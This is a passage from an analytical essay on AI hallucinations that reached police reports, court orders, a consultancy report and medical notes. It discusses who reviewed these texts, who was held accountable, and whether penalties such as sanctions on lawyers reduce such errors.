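Two groups should have caught this. The force has an intelligence unit that validates such material, but Cooke found that some of the report never went through the unit and that the intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report. Copilot's use was also unauthorised, and the most senior officers did not know about it at first. Outside the force, a Safety Advisory Group run by Birmingham City Council considers whether a match can go ahead safely. The committee thinks this group should have challenged the police harder, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

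The order of events matters for judging what the false statements did:

1. On 7 October the police briefed the group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the main briefing.
2. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. A commander replied the next day with a letter that contained inaccurate claims, some of them from an AI search.
3. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The police briefing that day did not repeat the letter's errors.
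4. On 24 October the group met to consider the question afresh, using the written report with the West Ham match in it. The ban stayed.

The invented match therefore cannot explain the original decision. The other false claims may have contributed, because Cooke thinks the commanders had them in mind when they chose what to recommend. But the police also expected large protests and had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". The group might well have banned the supporters even if nobody had used Copilot.

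Not all of the false information came from AI. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, including a claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders told him the figure was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later described the number as a "professional assumption". The report also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by pro-Palestinian activists. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, had distorted the force's account. Officers who already thought the supporters were dangerous had little reason to question a search result that supported their view.

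The ban kept Maccabi's supporters away from the match, and many Jewish residents of Birmingham told MPs they felt badly let down by the decision and by the force's failure to consult them first. Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the ban.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told MPs that AI had not produced the West Ham error, then wrote to correct himself. The committee accepted that his staff had not told him the truth before he gave evidence, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The home secretary said she had no confidence in him (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026), and he retired within days. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other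 officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

So far, this case differs from the moral crumple zone Elish describes. The most senior person lost his position first, and the investigators are looking at the people who approved the report as well as the person who ran the searches.

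### Court orders built on invented cases

A trial judge in the United States may ask the lawyer for one side to draft an order, and then sign it. In Georgia, this practice has twice put invented law into a court's ruling.

The first case began in October 2023, when Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen the divorce it had granted her husband the year before. He had notified her by publishing a notice instead of delivering the papers, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. According to the appeal ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

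Shahid's side noticed that the cases were fictitious and told the Court of Appeals. Lynch's reply did not address the point, and 11 of its own 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing on Shahid's request, and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases in the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written the brief. A hallucination is the likely cause, but nobody has proved it. Either way, the trial judge could have discovered the problem by looking up two cases.

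About ten weeks after that ruling, another Georgia judge signed an order with the same fault in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring and related crimes, had asked for a new trial. According to the state supreme court's decision, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie used AI software to draft the prosecution's briefs and a proposed order, and did not verify the citations it produced. The judge's order refusing a new trial contained at least nine citations to cases that do not exist or do not support the point. The prosecution's draft was 37 pages long and the signed order 33, according to Law & Crime, so somebody apparently edited the text without checking the cases in it.

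The false citations came up when the supreme court heard Payne's appeal in March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five cited cases did not exist and that the order misdescribed at least five more. She said she did not believe those citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she admitted in an affidavit that the software had generated them and identified 12 more false citations in her briefs.

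The court cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months, required her to complete 12 extra hours of training, and admonished her office. Two justices, however, thought the district attorney had already done enough by disciplining Leslie and changing the office's policies. The court urged trial judges to review draft orders knowing that AI may have written them, but it did not penalize the judge who signed this one. Payne lost nearly eight months and still had no valid answer to her request. An order based on real law might also refuse her a new trial, so the invented cases do not show that she deserves one.

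### Rulings that went out before review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. People in their own chambers had used AI to help prepare both. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities lawsuit misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotes. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, which Neals's chambers did not allow, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that misquoted state law and mentioned people who had nothing to do with the case.

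Both judges had a review procedure that could have caught the errors. Wingate told Congress that every draft in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one entered the public record before that review had happened. Neals gave a similar explanation and called the release of his draft "human error", according to TribLive. That explains the opinion's release, but not how it came to contain fake quotes. Both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), so each had formally approved a text that his chambers had not finished checking.

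The parties had to point out the errors and then wait for the courts to replace the rulings. The judges had to explain themselves publicly to a senator. Wingate's chambers now require a second independent review of each draft and a printed copy of every case it cites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Printing the cases is an easy and effective way to expose invented ones, but it helps with misused ones only if somebody reads the printouts.

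### A consultancy report with false references

The consultancy Deloitte produced an A$440,000 report for the Australian government in July 2025. The report cited academic papers and a court judgment that do not exist, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a South Korean article on AI and the law. Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivering it. The firm admitted using generative AI and issued a corrected version on 26 September, 12 weeks after the date on the original, with 14 of the 141 references removed.

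Deloitte refunded part of the fee. It said in its correction notice, which Willison quotes, that the changes do not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If that is true, the false references may not have led the government to a wrong decision, but a tenth of the report's references only made it look better supported.

The invented sources were hallucinations, and the failure to look them up was procedural. The known penalty fell on the company, as supporters of organisational accountability would want, but it was mild because the company kept the rest of its fee.

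### Medical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers scribes that the Canadian province had recommended to doctors. The auditor reviewed tests in which 20 systems wrote up simulated conversations between doctors and patients. There were two conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine of the systems invented information and added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

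The software hallucinated the blood tests. It may also have hallucinated the wrong drug name, or it may have misheard a similar-sounding one. The wrong drug could harm the patient more than an unnecessary blood test, even if the software only misheard the name.

Scribes could have produced these figures while inventing something in fewer than 45% of notes. If each system wrote up both conversations and the auditor counted any system that invented something in either, a system that does so in 26% of conversations would be counted about 45% of the time (1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45). Two conversations are also too few to represent ordinary medical practice.

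The auditor, Shelley Spence, found gaps in how the province's purchasing agency had evaluated the software, including problems with accuracy, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The minister responsible replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). That leaves doctors to catch the errors, when the province could have rejected the worst systems before any doctor used them. The tests involved no real patients, so the audit is evidence of a danger but doesn't establish that anyone was injured.

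A false medical note can also affect decisions outside the clinic. Suppose a scribe adds a lifting test to the notes of the warehouse worker's appointment, the doctor signs them without noticing, and they go into the worker's disability file. When a model later summarises the file, it reports the test accurately and cites the right page, and a careful caseworker who checks that page finds the test there. Only the doctor, the patient or a recording of the appointment could show that the test never took place, and the doctor will remember the appointment much better that afternoon than a year later.

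### How a reviewer stopped the error

The Georgia Supreme Court is the clearest example of an official reviewer who caught a hallucination and stopped it. An appeal court's task is to ask whether the reasons for a decision are sound, whereas a judge who already intends to rule for the prosecution has little reason to doubt a draft that supports that ruling. The citations also gave the justices specific cases to look up outside the draft, though the trial judge had as good a text and could have looked up the same cases.

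Opposing parties have an even stronger motive to look for errors. Shahid would have lost her case if nobody had noticed the fictitious citations. In New Jersey, Neals withdrew the opinion after a lawyer's letter pointed out the false quotes and misstated outcomes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. A claimant refused by a benefits office has the same motive, but she may not have a lawyer, and she can check the evidence only if the refusal letter identifies it and she can get her file.

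All three reviews compared the text with something its writer did not control. The chair of the Birmingham group, by contrast, asked the police to justify their own claim, and they supplied more false evidence. A New York lawyer made a similar mistake in 2023 when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real and believed its answer that they were. 정 argues that asking the AI again is not verification. The article recommends putting checks at the points where an error would cause harm, such as when a document leaves the organisation, and specifying who checks what against which source.

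The Georgia reviews were useful even though they came late, because courts can cancel a bad order after it takes effect. Stopping the errors before the judges signed would have been better. Clerks probably do this often, by looking up a case, finding nothing and deleting the citation, but nobody reports a mistake that was caught in a draft.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who approved the text | Where the truth could be found | Could the harm be undone? | Kind of fault |
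|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Senior officers | Fixture lists and official Dutch reports | No, the match is over | Hallucination, human exaggeration and skipped intelligence checks |
| Georgia divorce | A judge | Legal databases | Mostly, by a new hearing | Probable hallucination, in an order one side apparently drafted |
| Georgia murder appeal | A prosecutor, then a judge | Legal databases | Mostly, after months of delay | Hallucination, in an order one side largely drafted |
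| Federal rulings | Two judges | Legal databases and the case files | Mostly, by withdrawal | Hallucination and drafts released before review |
| Deloitte report | The firm | Library catalogues and legal databases | Mostly, by correction and part refund | Hallucination and unchecked references |
| Ontario medical notes | The doctor, in normal use | The doctor's memory or a recording | Only if someone notices before treatment | Hallucination, possible mishearing and weak testing |

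A person was formally in the loop every time a false statement reached an official document. This counts against a policy that requires only human approval. It does not refute the view that a person must decide, because that view requires someone to exercise judgement, and whoever signed the Georgia orders without looking up the cases exercised very little on that point.

Most of the checks also take little time. Searching for 141 references at two minutes each takes less than five hours, which is little work for a report that sold for A$440,000. Ordinary software could do much of this by looking up each title or case name in a database. In the Payne order, such a program should have flagged the cases that did not exist, but it would have passed the real ones that did not support the argument. Someone has to read the real cases to catch that, which takes more than a few minutes when an order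 cites dozens of them.

Whether the harm could be undone depended more on the type of decision than on the type of error. A written order can be appealed and replaced, though this takes months. Nobody can replay the match in Birmingham with the visiting fans present, and a patient who takes the wrong drug may be ill before anyone rereads the note. Late checks by an opponent or an appeal court are therefore a reasonable safety net only for decisions that can be reversed.

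### The errors nobody recorded

These are only the errors that someone found, and some institutions are much better than others at exposing mistakes. Courts publish their reasons, and every lawsuit has a losing side with a motive to find fault with them. A wrongful refusal of benefits that nobody appeals gets no such scrutiny. The large number of court cases among known hallucinations may therefore reflect how well courts expose errors more than where AI does the most harm.

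Incident counts do not show how often AI-assisted documents contain hallucinations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that confirm hallucinated material in legal filings. According to Willison, it grew from 116 cases on 25 May 2025 to 168 on 3 July, a rise of 45% in less than six weeks. Lawyers and litigants may have been using AI more, checking it less, or getting caught more often, and the total does not show which. No one knows how many documents people wrote with AI and got right, either. Ten faulty orders would be 1% of 1,000 AI-assisted orders but 0.01% of 100,000.

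Incident summaries can also introduce mistakes. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an online incident monitor entry labelled as AI-generated, states that the police used Copilot to draft the report and that the report led to the ban. Cooke's letter describes a search rather than drafting, and dates the original decision eight days before the meeting that received the report. Counting such entries as proven cases of AI causing a decision would overstate the evidence.

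The comparison with people is harder still, because few organisations collect human errors in this way. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case, which is good evidence that invented cases are a new problem in judges' chambers. But people misread real cases and overlook relevant ones, and appeal courts routinely correct these mistakes without anyone adding them to a database. The false figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a human error in the same report as the West Ham match, and it attracted far less attention.

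Official reviews of sampled decisions, such as the review of VA staff's cuts to veterans' payments, come closer to a fair comparison because the inspectors do not wait for complaints. An agency could review decisions by its model and its staff in the same way.

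## Who answers in law, and whether that makes errors rarer

The Georgia prosecutor who filed invented citations lost the right to appear before the state's highest court for six months, while the judge who signed them into an order faced no penalty. When a model hallucinates, the law can hold to account whoever signed the document, the organisation that deployed the model, and the company that developed it. In practice it treats them very differently, and there is little evidence on whether legal accountability makes further errors less likely.

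### The person who signs

On 13 November 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery fined a senior law partner $2,500 for a brief containing invented quotations and legal claims. The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) recounts the case, *Leiske v. Kidd*. The partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was trying out a tool the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and shorten arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. The other side pointed out the errors five days later. In a letter to the court, he attributed them to an oversight in the paralegal's check. He then filed a corrected brief in which he removed the quotation marks from the invented quotes but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

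Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports his arguments. The court held that this duty is personal and nondelegable, so a partner may ask a paralegal to check citations but remains responsible for the result. The partner in this case had to pay the fine himself. The rule keeps blame from falling on the most junior person, which happens in many of Elish's crumple zones. Holding the signer responsible is also easier to defend here than in a benefits office, because the partner chose the tool and decided how to check its output. He had far more control than a reviewer with 96 seconds per file.

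Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for what its lawyers file. The court excused this firm because it found the firm had taken reasonable precautions. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The court relied on written statements and held no evidentiary hearing. Showing that precautions were reasonable is easier than showing that they work, and a firm could take all of these without ever testing whether its lawyers catch planted errors. But if the court had fined the firm anyway, other firms would have had less reason to adopt such controls.

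In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant lost because of its lawyer's mistakes. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When Judge Failla demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he filed. In February 2026 she struck out the defendant's submissions and entered a default judgment against it. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had exposed the fake cases.

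Clients can rarely check their lawyers' citations, so the default judgment punished a company for something it probably could not have prevented. The company might sue the lawyer, but he works alone, and the judge had already reduced his bill because he could not afford it. The payment to the opposing attorney seems more useful because it rewards people for finding errors, which gives lawyers more reason to check their own citations before their opponents do.

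### The organisation that uses the system

The best-known ruling against a deployer involved a much smaller sum. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds for completed trips.

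In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, and that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal called the claim about liability "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

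Moffatt won without having to show that an employee was at fault. For anyone worried about a responsibility gap, this is the main attraction of deployer liability. The decision is a limited precedent, since it does not bind other courts or specify whether the chatbot was a language model. An airline could also pay many awards of this size before fixing the chatbot became cheaper.

In 2026 a German court ruled against Google over its AI summaries, a case that prompted Schneier and Sanders' essay on treating AI as a company's agent. Google both builds and deploys those summaries, so the court did not have to decide how two companies should share the blame. If the warehouse worker sued over an invented lifting test, a court would face that question, because the agency would have bought the model from another company.

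### The company that builds the model

In the European Union, developers will soon face a stricter rule under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

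The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug, as some did in the Ontario tests, and the patient took it and fell ill, she might have a claim under the directive. A European claimant who lost only her benefits because of an invented test would not.

Even the patient could have difficulty claiming under the directive. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a false sentence is a defect in the software or just bad information. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a model never to hallucinate. That argument would be harder to make for a scribe sold to doctors as accurate. The European Commission proposed a law to make negligence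 claims involving AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Developers use their contracts to pass much of the duty to customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance, medicine, law and essential government services. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, covers consumer-facing uses in fields such as health care, law and insurance. A qualified professional must review the output before anyone relies on it, and the customer must disclose that AI was involved.

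Anthropic's rule is stricter because it requires the reviewer to be qualified in the field. But neither policy specifies how long a review should take or how many errors the reviewer should catch. A qualified reviewer with 96 seconds per file could satisfy the wording of both. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but it loses revenue by doing so. The person whose claim the customer refused is not a party to the contract. The policies may be more useful to the developer after an accident, when it can say that the customer had promised to check.

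### Rules that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still put their side of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

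Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture such as clicking "approve" is not enough to get around Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For the warehouse worker, that would mean considering the file as well as the model's summary of it.

Another way around the article is to divide the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a loan applicant's score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency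 could say it had made no decision. In another case, in February 2025, the court added that handing over a complex formula does not count as an explanation.

By the same reasoning, a model's draft refusal could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always adopt it. However, the share of drafts adopted is a poor measure of how carefully caseworkers read them. In the illustrative office whose system is wrong 3% of the time, reviewers change only 217 of 10,000 decisions. From this figure alone, a court could not tell whether the reviewers were checking a good system carefully or approving nearly everything with little scrutiny. It would also need to know how long they spent on each file and how many planted errors they caught.

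The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act classifies AI systems used to decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

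Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it, though naming the bias in a statute is progress. After 20 hours of training, the doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the advice contained errors. Article 14 is stricter about certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, and requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. An inspector can check whether two people verified an identification much more easily than whether they were aware of automation bias.

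A California law of September 2026 prohibits employers from firing a worker by AI alone. How much it protects workers depends on what a manager must do for a firing not to count as the AI's decision alone. Under an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, an employer that relied mainly on a system's output to fire someone would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation. The reviewer would then have had something to compare with the output, as the reviewers who stopped the false citations in Georgia had.

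| Rule | What the person must do | What would probably be a mere formality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on US court filings | Make sure that the cited cases exist and support the argument | Signing a brief because someone else was supposed to check it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic usage policies | Review the output; for Anthropic, as a qualified professional | Approving a draft without opening the file |
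| GDPR Article 22 | Consider all the relevant data, with authority to change the decision | Adopting a score in nearly every case without considering anything else |
| AI Act Article 14 | Understand the system's limits and be able to override it | Having an override button but no time to find a reason to use it |
| California's law on firing | Take a real part in the decision | Signing a dismissal that the system chose |

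Only the first of these rules has a long public record of violations. A judge can look up a citation in minutes, but nobody can tell from a refusal letter whether the official who signed it considered all the relevant data.

### From one famous case to 2,334

If accountability makes errors rarer, the effect should be visible in court filings, where lawyers have faced public penalties for hallucinations since 2023. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first defended the citations and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

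The case was reported around the world, but it was not the first. eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a ruling in Maine eight days earlier, involving someone without a lawyer, and the database also includes a Brazilian decision from April 2023.

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, and it held 149 cases by early June. By late December it held 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database itself showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on 10 October. The latest count is 2,334, from Robert's interview with Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), published on 23 November.

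Not all of the 2,334 entries involve a punished lawyer, and many record only a warning. To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must usually have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Of the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer in October 2026, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment was $3,000.

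The total can only rise as Charlotin adds cases, so the number of new decisions shows the trend better. It fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Part of this fall may disappear as he finds older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, gives an October total of 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, but the database held only 712 cases just before the end of 2025. So he added about 230 older decisions late, increasing their number by nearly a third. If the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would have almost 500 cases, more than the first quarter has now. The earlier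 quarters may grow too, though he has had more time to find their cases.

### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Lawyers risk more than people who represent themselves, because they can lose their licence and clients, and courts have been more lenient with people who don't have lawyers. In New York, state judges were not imposing large fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If the threat of punishment were making lawyers more careful, their share of cases involving AI errors should fall, other things being equal.

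Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed the American entries in the database in October 2025. Vaquill's count a year later can be compared with that analysis, though the two sorted the entries slightly differently.

| American entries | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving lawyers | 114 | 587 | 5.1 times |
| Involving people without lawyers | 160 | 885 | 5.5 times |
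| Lawyers' share of the two groups | 42% | 40% | |

The lawyers' share hardly changed. This is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but other things probably changed during that year. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public, in which case a steady share could hide an improvement in how carefully they used it. More people may also have begun to file their own cases with a chatbot's help, which would have lowered the lawyers' share even if no lawyer had become more careful.

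Half of the 129 firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were lawyers who practised alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. She doesn't compare this with the share of all court filings that come from such firms, so the figures don't show that small firms make more mistakes. But the number of lawyers who practise alone limits what organisational accountability can do in this field, because such a lawyer is both the signer and the organisation, and has no colleague to write a policy or check a brief.

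### Why the count cannot settle the question

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a hallucination × share of those that a court notices and writes about*

Accountability is supposed to lower the second of these, but a rise in either of the others can hide the improvement, as in these invented figures:

| | First year | Second year |
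|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a hallucination | 4% | 2% |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 200 |

Here the error rate halves while the number of recorded cases rises fivefold. A newspaper would report that the problem was out of control.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, from American federal courts. The share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of federal civil cases filed by people without lawyers also rose, from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year.

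Comparing these figures with the database tells us very little about whether hallucinations per AI-assisted filing increased. American entries involving lawyers rose about 90-fold, from 4 in 2023 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026, while the share of complaints with AI text rose 18-fold. Dividing one by the other gives a fivefold increase, but the complaints include those by people without lawyers, and invented cases tend to appear in briefs rather than in complaints, which mostly set out facts. Also, in 2023 judges were not yet looking for hallucinations and Charlotin was not yet counting them.

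The detection software is another weak point. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls it "a suspect research method" and objects that Shah and Levy overlooked other reasons people represent themselves, such as the state of the economy. Shah and Levy report that the software flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms probably don't explain their result. It is harder to know how much AI text the software missed. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California.

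Even a good count of AI-assisted filings would not show whether legal accountability makes errors rarer, because the mix of people who file can change. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves, found that complaints flagged as AI-written did worse in court than others. It suggests that AI may lead people to bring cases they would not otherwise have brought, some of them weak. If these people also check citations less, the average error rate could rise even while every lawyer improved.

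The share of errors that courts notice and record is almost unknown. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives reasons to think it is low. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all the ones that are noticed, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The criteria for counting cases also differ. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

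The recent fall in cases is no easier to interpret. Charlotin attributes it to better models. An analysis covered by UA.News in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support, but it was a blog post without peer review and concerned academic sources. *Commit or Abstain?* cites contrary evidence that citation hallucinations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

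The errors may also be getting harder to detect. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court in the southern United States observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law attributed to real cases. These errors take longer to expose than invented cases, so if they have replaced invented cases in lawyers' filings, fewer entries in the database would not mean fewer errors.

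### Whether penalties deter

The same appeals court changed its mind about whether existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. It had considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the text it generated. Lawyers, judges and professors commented that existing rules already required accuracy. The court agreed and dropped the idea, concluding that those rules were enough. In February 2026 it fined Heather Hersh, a lawyer whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

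It based this on Charlotin's count, which then stood at 239 American cases involving lawyers. The conclusion may be right, but the count alone does not support it, because there might have been twice as many cases without the threat of fines.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes other courts that raised their penalties after finding that lighter ones had failed to deter. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range of penalties at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, a court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and one in Illinois had ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fake citations. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention.

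A rough calculation shows why small fines might not work. Checking 60 citations at five minutes each takes five hours, which costs $2,875 at the $575 hourly rate that Judge Failla accepted in *Flycatcher*. A lawyer who expects a $3,000 fine and puts the chance of being caught at one in ten would expect to lose only $300 by skipping the check. To outweigh the cost of checking, the fine would have to be nearly $29,000 or the chance of being caught about 96%. Most lawyers also care about their reputation, their clients and the truth, so the calculation doesn't describe how they usually behave. Still, it suggests that finding more errors could deter carelessness as much as raising the fines.

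Some lawyers do not seem to make any such calculation. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk caught fabricated quotes in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. The partner in *Leiske* had led his firm's training on the subject. Both lawyers knew the risk and were accountable for the result, but did not check. Reading about such cases may have led other lawyers to check their work, but nobody can count them.

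Courts also adjust penalties to how lawyers behave after an error is found. According to Vaquill, the court that fined Hersh wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Rewarding candor is a sensible way to get false citations out of the record quickly. It is less clear whether it makes lawyers check citations before filing, since they may expect an apology to reduce the penalty.

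A fair test would sample filings whether or not anyone had complained about them. Researchers could use software to look up every citation in filings from before and after a court adopted a new rule, and have people read the real cases. If the rule cut the share of filings with a hallucination from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also need to compare similar courts without the rule, because models improve in the meantime. Such comparisons may soon be possible. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify their citations, and Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to represent that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

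### What people have to answer for

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people make fewer automation errors when they know they will have to justify themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with the help of a computer that was usually right. Sometimes it failed to alert them to a problem, and sometimes it recommended an action that the other instruments showed to be wrong. The first failure can lead to the errors of omission described earlier, and the second to errors of commission.

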